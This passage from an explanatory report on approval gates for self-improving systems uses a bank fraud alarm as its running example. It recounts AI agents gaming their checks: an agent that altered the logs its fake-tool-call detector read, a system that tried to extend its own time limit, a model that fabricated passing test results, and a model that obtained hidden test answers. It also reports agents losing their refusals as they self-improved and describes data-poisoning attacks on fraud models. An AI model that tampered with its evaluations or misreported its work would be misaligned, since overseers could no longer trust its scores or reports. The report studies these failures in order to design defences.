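In the bank's payment test, for example, suppose one candidate is truly two points better than the incumbent, another is no better, and each disagrees with the incumbent on 10% of payments. On 250 test payments, the two candidates' expected results are about one standard deviation apart. The gap grows with the square root of the number of cases, so on 4,000 payments it is about four standard deviations. That raises the ceiling for a million rounds from 87 to about 226,000.

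The sign test from the previous section can therefore meet both of Scrivens's requirements. Its error rates add up to no more than 5%, and it can accept 80% of two-point improvements in every round if the number of fresh cases per round keeps growing. Even the millionth test needs only about 17,000 cases, although the total over an endless run has no limit. But a percentage score can't keep rising by two points, and detecting smaller, later gains takes larger tests.

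Scrivens argues that learning from earlier rounds only changes how strict a gate is, because the trade-off between its two error rates stays the same. This argument works if the gate keeps using the same features, but not if it runs more tests, because more tests improve the trade-off itself. The extension to changing distributions doesn't cover this case either, since it assumes that the separation stays below some fixed limit.

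Scrivens's own experiments support the objection. When three other safety gates could run the full simulation on every candidate, two of them accepted safe changes without accepting any unsafe ones. Scrivens considers the computation this requires a drawback. In a similar experiment with the robot controller, one full check took 0.41 seconds. That delay matters for a system that changes itself thousands of times an hour, but not for a loop that tests one candidate a night.

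### Proving that nearby changes are safe

Scrivens's alternative is to prove a whole region safe at once. Start from a version that has passed a thorough safety check with some margin, m. Then find a number L, called a Lipschitz constant, such that moving the parameters by a distance d changes the measured behaviour by at most L × d. Every version closer than

r = m / L

must also be safe, because it can't have used up the margin. The gate only has to measure how far a candidate is from the checked version.

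Suppose the bank allows at most 1,100 false alarms a day and the threshold of 0.80 produces 800, so the margin is 300. If lowering the threshold by 0.01 never adds more than 40 false alarms, L is 4,000 and r is 0.075. The gate can then accept 0.75 without testing it against the limit on false alarms, but the bank still needs a test to find out whether 0.75 is an improvement.

Scrivens presents the method as a contrast between verification and classification, but the new gate also sorts candidates by a fixed feature, their distance from the checked version. The theorem doesn't apply to this gate because safe and unsafe candidates don't overlap at short distances. The lesson for a builder is to find a feature with a region that contains no unsafe candidates, and a proof is one way to find it.

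The method accepts only small changes. In the robot experiments, it rejected every candidate as large as those given to the other gates. Scrivens's comparison of 87 acceptances with 500,000 assumes that half of the proposed changes are small enough to fall within the safe distance. In one experiment, the best change inside a single region improved the robot's performance by about 3%. Moving beyond that region requires checking the safety of a version near its edge and, if it passes, setting a new region around it. Ten such regions brought the gain to about 10%.

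Scrivens also tried the method on GPT-2, a 2019 language model, changing only 147,456 parameters added to the model. A change counted as safe if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its level after training. All 50 random changes inside the region were safe, and Scrivens estimates that the gate accepts 35% of safe changes.

The result depends on L, which Scrivens estimated from sample changes and multiplied by five for safety. Without a proven L, the claim that the region is safe rests on that estimate and the 50 tests, and 50 successes can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 6%. The formula gives a radius of about 97, but the experiment capped it at 2.53, so the tests didn't cover most of the region that the formula would allow. Even a model that predicts text well can write something harmful.

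Scrivens calculated L without relying on sampling for small networks with up to 17,408 parameters. For the largest network, the proven radius was about 770 times smaller than the estimated one.

The companion experiments show that a gate can accept unsafe changes when part of its guarantee is uncertain. In a version of the robot-arm task with obstacles, one of five runs made six false acceptances in 400 checks. In another, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters passed every safety check based on ten test prompts. When Scrivens repeated the training with 50 prompts, 20 of 49 checks failed and the final model didn't meet the safety standard.

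## How does a system learn to pass its gate without improving?

A gate can have plenty of test cases and still accept a change that makes the system worse. This happens when the change games the gate, raising the score without improving what the score is meant to measure. Larger tests and error budgets don't prevent this, because they only guard against changes that pass by luck.

A candidate can pass its gate without improving by exploiting a gap in the measure, altering the measuring equipment, or giving up a quality that nobody measures.

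### Selection without intent

Suppose the bank lets its loop rewrite the fraud alarm's code, and that code also writes the list the gate uses to count false alarms. One candidate has a bug that leaves half of the 800 false alarms off the list. The system still stops all 800 customers, but the gate now calculates the day's value as 160 × 100 − 400 × 5 = €14,000 instead of €12,000, so it adopts the candidate.

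This can happen without any intent. If one candidate in 100 has such a bug, the chance of meeting at least one in 100 rounds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Once such a bug gets through, the gate will reject a later candidate that fixes it, because the fix will seem to cost the bank €2,000 a day. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) distinguishes this from cheating on a single task because a self-improving agent passes its changes on to later versions, so the failures can build up.

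Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, describe a 2002 case in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design a circuit that would produce a steady signal at 25,000 cycles per second. They left out capacitors, which such circuits normally need to keep time. The score rewarded any measurable signal, then the right frequency, then steadiness. One circuit scored almost perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency was jumping about. The circuit was a radio receiver that amplified waves from nearby computers, and these looked steady enough during the two milliseconds that the test sampled.

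Simple programs can evolve to behave differently under test. In 2001, Wilke and colleagues were studying self-copying programs and wanted to prevent mutations that sped up copying. They tested each mutant in a separate environment and discarded it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because some programs had evolved not to copy when they received the test environment's inputs, and so they passed. The self-referring candidate in *The Self-Improvement Problem* works similarly, but its builders have to design it, whereas these programs arose from random mutation and a filter.

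A stronger proposer finds more gaps. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that learned to play the computer game NetHack, with extra rewards based on what a language model judged to be progress. Its task was to reach the Oracle, a character deep in a dungeon, but the scoring code checked only what the screen showed. The agent passed this check in 40% of attempts by staying on the first level and eating something that made its character hallucinate, until another monster appeared on the screen as the Oracle. Earlier methods had never found this loophole, and the researchers suspected that the language model's guidance had made the search more thorough.

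A proposer that works from the test cases can write them into the program. *Harmony Harness* (2026) reports a coding agent that scored 100% on 30 security tasks, where the original version had a combined score of 46.7. The result was an artefact, because the gate relied on the same tasks that the proposer was optimizing for. This is an extreme case of the overfitting described in earlier sections, and testing on new tasks would reveal it. That check would not have caught the radio, however, because it would have passed any two-millisecond test in the same laboratory.

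### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-documented case of a self-improving system that altered its measuring equipment is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a self-rewriting coding agent. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, began with one simple agent, a language model with a tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting files. The language model stayed the same throughout, and the loop changed the code around it. Each round has four steps:

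1. The system picks a parent from its archive of agents. A high score raises an agent's chance of selection and a large number of offspring lowers it, but every agent keeps some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at a set of coding tasks and suggests one new feature.
3. The parent writes that feature into a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts ten coding tasks, and more if it does well enough. It enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

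An agent with a low score can therefore enter the archive, but it will probably have fewer offspring. Keeping weak agents helped, because twice in the best agent's lineage a version scored lower than its parent but had descendants that outscored every earlier agent.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. On SWE-bench, which asks an agent to fix reported problems in real software, the share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14% to 38% on the tasks that guided the search. The final agent solved only 30.7% of the full Polyglot benchmark, although the original agent had scored about the same on both sets (14.0% and 14.2%). The winner's curse produces this kind of drop, but the agent's score had still more than doubled. The loop had added features such as replacing part of a file instead of the whole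 file, and making several attempts at a task before choosing the best.

The full system scored higher than two control runs designed to test which parts of the design mattered. In one, the original agent wrote every change, so the agent writing the changes never improved. Scores rose early and then levelled off. In the other, the loop had no archive and always built on the latest working version, so one bad change held back every later version.

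The gains also carried over to tasks outside the search. The best agent from the SWE-bench run solved 28.9% of Polyglot, double the original agent's score. The best agent from the Polyglot run improved less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% compared with the original agent's 20%. Giving the SWE-bench agent a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, raised its score to 59.5%, while the original agent scored 19% with the same model. Most of the improvement in coding therefore seems to be real.

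### The missing markers

When its input became very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the language model in the main SWE-bench run, sometimes wrote out a command and a made-up result instead of running the command. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI's account of the system it built with university researchers, gives the example of a log that listed all the tests as passed, although none had run. The agent later read this log and treated its changes as tested.

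Zhang and colleagues used the loop to try to stop the model from faking tool calls. Whenever the agent really used a tool, its code wrote special markers into the log. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, a detector counted this as a fake tool call. An agent could earn up to one point per task for having no fakes, and a second point if it also used a tool every time it called the model. The score was the average over three tasks, so the maximum was 2.

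The loop ran for 150 rounds. Agent 96 legitimately scored 1.67. Its ancestors had improved the records of tool use, then tried remedies such as deleting a made-up result from the text when no tool had run. Deleting the result also removes the text that the detector checks for, but it addresses the original problem if the agent no longer reads that result.

Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two changes, one of which replaced the marked log entries with unmarked ones in a different format. The detector needed the markers to find fakes, so it found none, but the model still reported tool use that had not happened. Selection on score alone would have ranked this agent above the one that reported its tool use accurately.

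The loop rewarded the change whatever the reason for it, and it's unclear whether the proposer was trying to defeat the detector. It had been told to leave the markers alone, which makes an innocent mistake less likely. But it couldn't see the detector's code, and a comment in the new code describes the change as a move to a structured format, which could be ordinary tidying. Zhang and colleagues found that gaming was more frequent when the agent could see the detector's code, so at least some of the gaming probably relied on what the agent had read.

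The researchers found the problem by reading the code. Sakana AI credits the archive, which records every change and the agent it came from, so a person who reads it could trace the perfect score to the edit that produced it. This was easy because the lineage had only two changes and the perfect score looked suspicious. It would be much harder if the missing markers had raised the score by 2% somewhere in a line of 80 changes.

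Hiding the detector was not enough, because the agent's code wrote the log that the detector read. The bank has the same weakness if the alarm's code writes the list of false alarms. Safeguards therefore have to protect the evaluator's inputs as well as its code.

An older incident involved a time limit. *The AI Scientist* (2024) introduced a system that proposes machine-learning experiments, writes and runs the code, and drafts a paper. When some experiments exceeded the time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. This early version had few restrictions on what its code could do. Some of its language-model experiments also got better results by leaking information about the text the model was supposed to predict, which the measure failed to rule out. A later version produced a paper that passed peer review at a workshop, according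 to *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), which still lists trust in such a system's results as an unsolved problem.

### Losing what nobody measures

A loop can also do harm when the score is accurate and the measuring equipment is intact. The gate doesn't protect qualities that the score leaves out, and if one of them interferes with the task, the gate favours candidates that have less of it.

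Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested this by letting agents improve at ordinary tasks and then checking their safety. In one experiment, a coding agent worked through SWE-bench for three rounds and saved strategies from its attempts. In another, a search spent 20 rounds improving an agent's workflow on short programming problems. They then gave both agents requests for harmful code, which neither loop had included. They also tried adding a reminder to each improved agent, telling the first to treat its memories as references rather than rules and the second to consider safety when combining answers.

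| | Before | After | After, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: harmful requests carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: harmful requests carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The new workflow generated three answers and chose the best, which is a sensible way to solve programming problems. But when the request was harmful, it tended to choose the most detailed answer, which was often the most dangerous. A gate that scored only programming problems could not detect this, because none of them called for a refusal. The reminders recovered only part of what the agents had lost.

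An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from its memory. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent every ten rounds. It behaved steadily until round 60, when its safety collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it associated refunds with good ratings. A bank that checked such an agent only in its first month could miss a change like this.

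In a related test with 40 prepared cases, leading models were given memories of past actions and their ratings. In more than 60% of cases, they chose actions that had earned good ratings but harmed the customer or the company, which they never did without the memories. The researchers wrote the memories themselves, so the test shows how easily a misleading history can steer an agent, but not how often agents build up such histories on their own.

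The results for tools also call for caution. Eight language models each created a tool for a harmless task and were then given a second task in which security mattered. On average, 65.5% of these attempts were unsafe, either because the tool had a flaw or because the agent used it carelessly. There is no earlier rate to compare this with, so it doesn't show that the agents had become less safe.

Unmeasured qualities don't always get worse. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) took a line of agents that a loop had selected by a numerical grade and tested them on a different kind of task, writing fast code for graphics processors. Later agents gamed these tasks less often than earlier ones, although the grade had never measured gaming. The paper doesn't establish which changes were responsible. One lineage is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that every long-running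 loop drifts towards cheating. When a grade is hard to cheat, careful work may be the better way to raise it.

### When the tester has to decide what counts

By 2026, gaming had become common enough to disrupt the measurement of leading AI models. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

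METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected this more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In some cases the model had obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
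|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as robust. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide. METR believed that the model was not far ahead of its rivals in software work, based on the general trend and on other benchmark results that OpenAI supplied. The highest figure therefore probably reflects the tests more than the model's ability. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

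Although GPT-5.6 Sol was not modifying itself in these tests, the result matters for narrow loops because many of them use a language model to propose changes, and a simple gate counts every pass as a success. Such a gate, comparing this model with one that didn't cheat and had a time horizon of 20 hours, would have chosen the wrong model by a wide margin.

METR's usual rule also depends on detecting the cheating. A loop that penalizes only what it detects can select candidates whose cheating is harder to detect. METR raises this worry about future models, saying that if they show less open misbehaviour, testers will need to know whether they have stopped misbehaving or become better at avoiding detection.

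### Does a narrow score leave less to exploit?

A builder of narrow loops could reply that most of these systems were general agents with a lot of freedom. The fraud alarm's gate has no judge to persuade, because it applies a fixed formula that always gives the same records the same score.

Dharna and colleagues describe a system in which one language model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills each puzzle required. The first model began adding comments that claimed its simple puzzles needed advanced skills, and the second copied those claims into its labels. A formula that only counts frauds could not be misled this way. The researchers solved the problem by removing the comments before labelling.

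But a fixed formula can still have gaps, as the radio circuit shows. *SpecBench* (2026) includes an earlier study of agents that repeatedly optimized code against a quick numerical measure. The optimizations improved that measure without improving performance on the real task in 73.8% of cases for graphics-processor code and 46.8% for a set of algorithm problems. Gaming became more common as the search went on, rising from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. These figures count every gain that failed to carry over, so some cases may be accidental overfitting. The distinction matters little to a bank, because the real gain is missing either way. Ordinary software tests are incomplete too. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 4,892 code changes by ten agents, in which even changes that passed the tests could alter different files and functions than human developers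 had.

How the fraud alarm's loop could pass its gate without improving depends largely on its edit surface. A loop that can only move the threshold can't tamper with the list of false alarms. It also can't exploit the flat price of €100 per fraud by catching small frauds in place of large ones, because lowering the threshold only adds alarms and raising it only removes them.

A loop that can retrain the model has no such restriction. Suppose a new model catches 30 more frauds of €10 each but misses 20 frauds of €400 each that the current model caught, with the same number of false alarms. The gate counts ten more frauds, so its estimate of the alarm's value rises from €12,000 to €13,000 a day, but the bank saves only €300 on the small frauds and loses €8,000 on the large ones. Once somebody notices the problem, the bank can easily fix it by scoring each fraud at its actual amount.

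Even a change to the threshold can pass the gate while making something worse that the score doesn't measure. Suppose 5,000 of the day's 99,800 honest payments come from customers who are travelling abroad, and 200 of the 800 false alarms fall on them. Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.75 adds 150 false alarms, and say 120 of these fall on travellers. The system now stops 6.4% of travellers' honest payments instead of 4%, while the rate for everyone else rises only from 0.63% to 0.66%. The score counts the extra false alarms as a €750 cost whoever they fall on, and the gate accepts the change. The bank will see the harm to travellers in its score only if it counts them separately.

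## What happens when a system's decisions shape the data it learns from?

So far, the bank has known the outcome of every payment in its tests. In practice, its staff check only the payments that set off an alarm. The bank finds out about a missed fraud only if the cardholder notices it and complains. The current threshold therefore determines which outcomes the bank learns, and the loop uses those outcomes to set the next one. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

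### Frauds that vanish from the records

Suppose nobody complains, so the bank knows only about the frauds that set off an alarm. A new manager wants fewer false alarms and sets the gate to score each threshold by the share of its alarms that are right. The proposer resubmits 0.90, which the gate rejected in an earlier round.

| | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 960 | 500 |
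| Correct alarms | 160 | 130 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 16.7% | 26% |
| Missed frauds | 40 | 70 |
| Share of fraud caught | 80% | 65% |
| Value per day | €12,000 | €11,150 |

The gate accepts the change, which costs the bank €850 a day. The bank's records now contain 130 frauds a day instead of 160, so fraud appears to have fallen by 19%. The alarm also appears to catch every fraud, because the records contain only frauds that set it off.

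Even if the manager goes back to scoring in euros, the gate can't correct the mistake once the data from the old threshold is out of date. Testing a threshold of 0.80 requires the outcomes of the 460 payments that score between 0.80 and 0.90, and nobody has checked them. If the bank treats unchecked payments as honest, the gate counts the 30 frauds among them as false alarms and values 0.80 at 130 × 100 − 830 × 5 = €8,850, far below the €11,150 it calculates for the incumbent. If the gate leaves unchecked payments out, the two thresholds get the same value, and a greedy gate keeps the incumbent.

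The same thing happens at any threshold. Lowering it never looks like an improvement, but raising it sometimes does, if only by luck, so over many rounds the threshold can rise but not fall. New test payments help against overfitting but not against this problem, because every new batch has the same gap.

Retraining the model can make the problem worse. If the training data includes the 70 missed frauds as honest payments, the new model learns to give similar payments lower scores, and more fraud drops below the threshold.

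### Checking payments at random

The bank can fill the gap by checking some payments that didn't set off an alarm. At the original threshold of 0.80, 40 of the day's 99,040 unflagged payments are fraudulent, or one in 2,476. To find ten missed frauds by random sampling, staff would have to review about 25,000 payments, which would take more than 800 hours at two minutes each. The estimate would still be rough, because the number of frauds in a sample that size typically varies by about three in either direction. Ten frauds would suggest that the alarm misses about 40 a day, but the true number could easily be 27 or 53.

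Reviews find more fraud if staff concentrate on payments just below the threshold. In the first section's test, the 160 payments between 0.75 and 0.80 included ten frauds, so checking all of them finds as many frauds as 25,000 random reviews. These reviews are enough to compare a threshold of 0.75 with one of 0.80. But they don't cover the other 30 missed frauds, which may include a new kind of fraud that the model doesn't recognize.

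The bank can combine the two methods if it sets in advance the probability that staff will check each payment. Suppose they check half of the 160 payments near the threshold and 1% of the 98,880 below 0.75, a total of about 1,070 checks a day. Each fraud they find near the threshold counts as two, and each one further down counts as 100. On an average day they find 5 near the threshold and 0.3 further down, which gives the correct total of 5 × 2 + 0.3 × 100 = 40. It would take about a month to find ten of the low-scoring frauds, so the bank would be slow to notice a new kind of fraud among them.

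### Runaway feedback in predictive policing

Police forces have a similar problem when they use crime records to decide where to send patrols, because officers mostly discover crime in the places they visit. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues studied this in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), using a simple model of one officer and two areas.

The model is an urn of red balls for area A and black balls for area B. Each day the officer draws a ball, visits the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour. The share of black balls is both the estimate of B's share of crime and the chance that the officer goes to B.

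If both areas have the same crime rate, the model does not reliably learn this. The share of black balls settles at a random value that depends on the starting balls and the early draws. With one ball of each colour at the start, a final split of 90 to 10 is as likely as an even one.

If the crime rates differ even slightly, the officer eventually spends all their time in one area. In an example from Ensign and colleagues, the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B. With equal patrols, B produces 52.4% of new records on average. This sends the officer to B slightly more often, which makes the next records more unequal. The expected ratio of B's new records to A's is always 1.1 times the ratio of their patrols, so patrols keep shifting until B gets them all.

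They also ran the model with figures for drug crime in two areas of Oakland, California. If patrols had been proportional to the estimated crime rates, the officer would have gone to the first area 56.7% of the time, but in the simulation that share moved towards 100%.

Crime reports from residents help because they don't depend on where the officer goes. When reported and discovered crimes had equal weight, the model still settled on the wrong split, but it came much closer to the right one. The paper's formula puts the first area's share at about 60%. Complaints from cardholders could help the bank in the same way. However, this result assumes that residents report crime at its true rate, and a cardholder may never notice a fraud of €10.

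Ensign and colleagues correct for this by discarding discovered crimes in proportion to how often the officer visits. Suppose the officer goes to A 90% of the time and the two areas have equal crime. The police discard 90% of the records from A and 10% of those from B. The remaining records are in the ratio 0.9 × 0.1 to 0.1 × 0.9, or 1 to 1, matching the equal crime in the two areas. The bank's method of counting some frauds as two and others as 100 uses the same principle but doesn't discard any data.

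The correction also worked in simulations of PredPol, a commercial policing program, without any change to the program. The uncorrected predictions varied wildly between runs, while the corrected ones were still noisy but stayed around the right split. Ensign and colleagues warn that the correction might fail if discovered crimes don't reflect true crime rates.

The correction also needs some patrols in every area, because an area that officers never visit has no discovered crimes to keep or discard. The fraud alarm has this problem from the start. The bank checks nothing below the threshold, so it needs to add random checks before it can correct anything.

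### When does retraining settle?

In the policing model, patrols affect only which crimes the police know about. Predictions can also change the outcome itself. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a higher interest rate to people it considers likely to default. The higher payments then make them more likely to default.

Suppose 10% of a group of borrowers would default at the ordinary interest rate, and each percentage point of predicted risk leads to extra interest that raises the true default rate by 0.3 points. If the model predicts 10%, then 13% default. After retraining, it predicts 13%, and 13.9% default. The next round brings the default rate to about 14.2%, and it eventually settles at 10 / (1 − 0.3), or about 14.3%.

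Perdomo and colleagues call this a stable point, because retraining on the data the model produces gives back the same model. The prediction is now accurate, but the bank's own interest rates cause 4.3 of the 14.3 points. The bank can't discover this by testing the model's accuracy.

Their main theorem gives a condition under which repeated retraining settles at a single stable point:

ε < γ / β

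Here ε limits how far the data can shift for a given change in the model. The other two numbers describe the loss, the penalty for wrong predictions. γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and β limits how fast its slope changes when the model or the data changes. Each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ. In the loan example, with squared error as the loss, γ equals β and ε is 0.3, so each retraining removes 70% of the remaining distance. If each point of predicted risk added a full point to the default rate, the predictions would keep rising until they reached 100%.

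Retraining can also alternate between models forever. Suppose fraudsters use either foreign shops or petrol stations, whichever the alarm doesn't cover. The bank retrains on last month's fraud at foreign shops, so the fraudsters move to petrol stations. Next month the alarm covers petrol stations, and they move back. Each new model is accurate only for the previous month. Perdomo and colleagues prove that such failures are possible whenever ε reaches γ/β or the loss lacks the required shape. The losses of large neural networks generally lack that shape, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that retraining is then not guaranteed to settle.

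A system can still settle when it fails the condition. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender whose applicants changed details such as their number of credit lines to look safer. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants could change little and failed to settle when they could change a lot. A variant that adjusted the model in small steps also settled in the milder cases, although none of these met the theoretical condition for that variant.

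A stable point isn't necessarily the best model either, because a different model might produce data on which it makes fewer errors. The stable point and the best model are close together if the data respond only weakly to the model and the loss meets certain conditions. The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, which isn't true if fraudsters keep learning, and that the bank sees a fair sample of outcomes. With selective labels, the loop could settle at a threshold that misses most fraud and still look accurate in its own records.

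### Fraudsters who shape the data

Fraudsters can also feed a loop data meant to weaken it, an attack called poisoning. One method is to trigger false alarms so that the alarm costs the bank more. Suppose the threshold is 0.80, the gate scores in euros, and fraudsters use their own cards to make 171 harmless payments a day that score between 0.80 and 0.90. Each false alarm costs the bank €5, so the value of the present threshold falls from €12,000 to €11,145. A threshold of 0.90 doesn't flag these payments and is still worth €11,150, so a greedy gate accepts it.

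The fraudsters can then stop. The alarm now misses 30 more frauds a day, and without random checks nothing would lead the gate to restore the threshold to 0.80. The gate approved the move to 0.90 because that threshold was slightly better while the attack lasted, not by luck.

A slower method changes what the alarm treats as normal. Suppose a rule flags any payment of more than twice a shop's average, and the loop recalculates that average every week from the payments that passed. Honest customers at one shop spend €50 on average, so the limit starts at €100. A fraudster makes a share p of the payments there, each just under the limit. If this week's average is a, next week's is about

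50(1 − p) + 2pa

If the fraudster makes 10% of the payments, the limit settles at €112.50. At 40%, it settles at €300. At 60%, it rises to €160, €232 and €318 in the first three weeks and never settles. The mathematics is the same as in the loan example, except that here the fraudster chooses how strongly the data respond to the limit.

Every fraudulent payment in this example was within the limit when the fraudster made it. A gate that only compares each new limit with last week's could therefore accept every change, much as a series of drug trials can produce bio-creep.

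The bank could use the median payment instead of the average. As long as the fraudster makes fewer than half the payments, the median can't rise above the largest honest payment. The bank could also limit how much influence any one card has on the calculation, or test every new version on a set of older, carefully checked frauds as well as on recent data. But these defences make the alarm slower to adapt to honest changes. If the shop starts selling expensive furniture, its customers will set off false alarms for longer.

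### Approving changes while the world drifts

Data can also drift without any feedback or attack, and when it does, the earlier policies against bio-creep lose their guarantees. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) presents L2A ("learning to approve"), a policy designed for changing conditions.

L2A considers many approval strategies, from ones that accept new versions quickly to ones that require long testing, and gives more weight to those that have done well on recent data. Suppose an optimistic strategy has an average loss of 0.30 a month and a cautious one 0.10, and each month L2A multiplies a strategy's weight by e^(−2 × loss). If the two start with equal weights, the cautious strategy has about 98% of the total weight after ten months.

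L2A can also abstain, in which case the software makes no prediction and incurs a fixed penalty. The bank, for example, could refer a payment to a member of staff. If the penalty for abstaining is δ and the builders allow a margin of ε, Feng proves that the expected average loss is at most δ + ε. The proof allows the data to change in response to the software's own decisions, as long as no period differs too much from the recent past. In simulations and on real data, L2A abstained more when performance dropped often and approved good changes quickly when conditions were stable.

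The guarantee's usefulness depends on what can be done with cases the system doesn't predict. A hospital may be able to send difficult cases to a doctor, but the bank can't have its staff review 100,000 payments a day. Because the guarantee applies to an average, it also allows a few very bad months. The most serious obstacle for the fraud alarm is that Feng assumes a random sample of cases with known outcomes in every period, which the bank doesn't have unless it pays for random checks.

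### The X-15 crash

The X-15 was an American rocket plane that flew to the edge of space in the 1960s. Its tail surfaces had almost no effect in very thin air but a strong effect lower down, so the best control settings changed greatly during a flight. One of the three X-15s had an adaptive control system that adjusted its own gain, which is how far the system moved the tail surfaces to correct a given error in the aircraft's motion.

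NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how the system raised the gain until the controls began to oscillate slightly, then adjusted it to keep the oscillation below a preset size. The gain therefore depended on a signal that it helped to produce.

The system flew 65 times and generally worked well. It was most useful outside the atmosphere and during re-entry, where it steadied the aircraft better than the fixed-gain systems in the other two X-15s. But large commands could overload the electronics and hide the small oscillation. The system then raised the gain too far, much as the bank's loop can keep raising its threshold when missed frauds don't appear in the records. On two flights, the pilot briefly lost roll control.

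On 15 November 1967, the X-15 broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. Barshi, Statler and Orr's *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* traces the accident to the motor of an experiment on the wing. A minute after launch, electrical arcing from the motor began to disturb the aircraft's systems, and it continued for almost three minutes. Adams reported warning lights, but ground control kept telling him the flight looked good. The aircraft drifted off its heading and went into a spin.

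The aircraft came out of the spin after three turns and entered an upside-down dive. Seven seconds later, the adaptive system began driving the tail surfaces back and forth to their limits as fast as they could move. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after that.

Barshi and colleagues conclude that an oscillation caused by the adaptive system destroyed the aircraft, although the system didn't start the accident. Engineers already knew that the system tended to oscillate near its maximum gain. Adams could probably have prevented the final oscillation by switching the system off when he changed to manual control, but he seems to have forgotten. Barshi and colleagues also think that the aircraft would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had ended the mission when the faults appeared.

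Parts of the design unrelated to adaptation also contributed to the accident. According to NASA, the same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so a large demand for one could leave no control over the other. The self-adjusting gain was a direct cause of the break-up but only one of several causes of the accident. It's uncertain whether Adams could have recovered from the dive with a fixed gain. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, describe the accident as the only fatal one in flight up to that time involving an aircraft or spacecraft with an adaptive control system.

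## Which engineering safeguards keep the loop within bounds?

A loop that runs for long enough will probably adopt some bad changes, whatever gate it uses. Builders can still limit how much damage a bad change does and how long it lasts. Most of the safeguards come from ordinary software engineering, and each one takes time, costs money or makes the loop miss some improvements.

### Limits on what may change

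The simplest safeguard is a hard range, a limit in code that the loop can't edit. If the bank allows only thresholds between 0.70 and 0.90, the selective labels problem can't push the threshold above 0.90, where the alarm is worth €850 a day less than at 0.80. Without the range, the threshold could rise round after round until the alarm caught nothing. But if the best threshold is one day 0.92, the loop can't reach it until a person widens the range.

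The bank could also limit each change to 0.05 and allow only one a month, so that it can see the effects of one change before making the next. Small changes can still add up, as in bio-creep. Steps of 0.01 a month would take the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 in ten months. A second limit, of 0.05 from the last threshold that a person reviewed, would stop the loop at 0.85. These limits also delay good changes, and a month is a long time to wait when a new kind of fraud appears.

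Limits on the size of a change work much better for numbers than for text or code. Deleting the single word "not" from a prompt can reverse an instruction. When a loop edits text or code, the files it can write to and what the new code can do when it runs matter more than the size of the edit.

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) describes a strict version of this for a program that supervises AI agents. In the program's first form, its loop proposes changes in a small language that can express only policy rules, such as a threshold or a blocked category. The language has no terms for the tests, so the loop can't propose edits to them. The program may tighten its policy by itself, but a person must approve any change that loosens it. In a demonstration, it tightened the policy without approval by lowering the threshold for notifying a person from 0.80 to 0.59.

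That rule suits a system whose extra alerts do little harm. At the bank, a loop that could only become stricter would stop more and more honest customers, so the bank has to treat both tightening and loosening as risky.

### Keeping the gate out of reach

To prevent tampering, the loop should run under an account that can submit a candidate and read the gate's decision, but can't write to the gate's code, its test data or its record of how much of the error budget the loop has used. The gate's inputs need protection too, since the Darwin Gödel Machine got past a hidden detector by changing the log that the detector read. The bank should therefore count false alarms from the records of the system that blocks cards, not from a list that the alarm writes.

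The ledger is easy to overlook. Under the schedule described earlier, 20 tests use 20/21 of the 5% budget, or about 4.8%. If the count were reset after every 20 tests, five such runs could bring the total chance of a false acceptance to almost 24%. This could happen by accident, because a program that stores the count in memory loses it at every restart.

Even a protected test set becomes less reliable if the loop keeps reusing it. The bank can solve this by testing on new payments, but it has to wait for them and pay staff to identify the fraudulent ones.

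### Checking the gate itself

The code that enforces these protections can also contain mistakes. A later version of Soni's program can change its own abilities as well as its policy, and five rules govern its gate:

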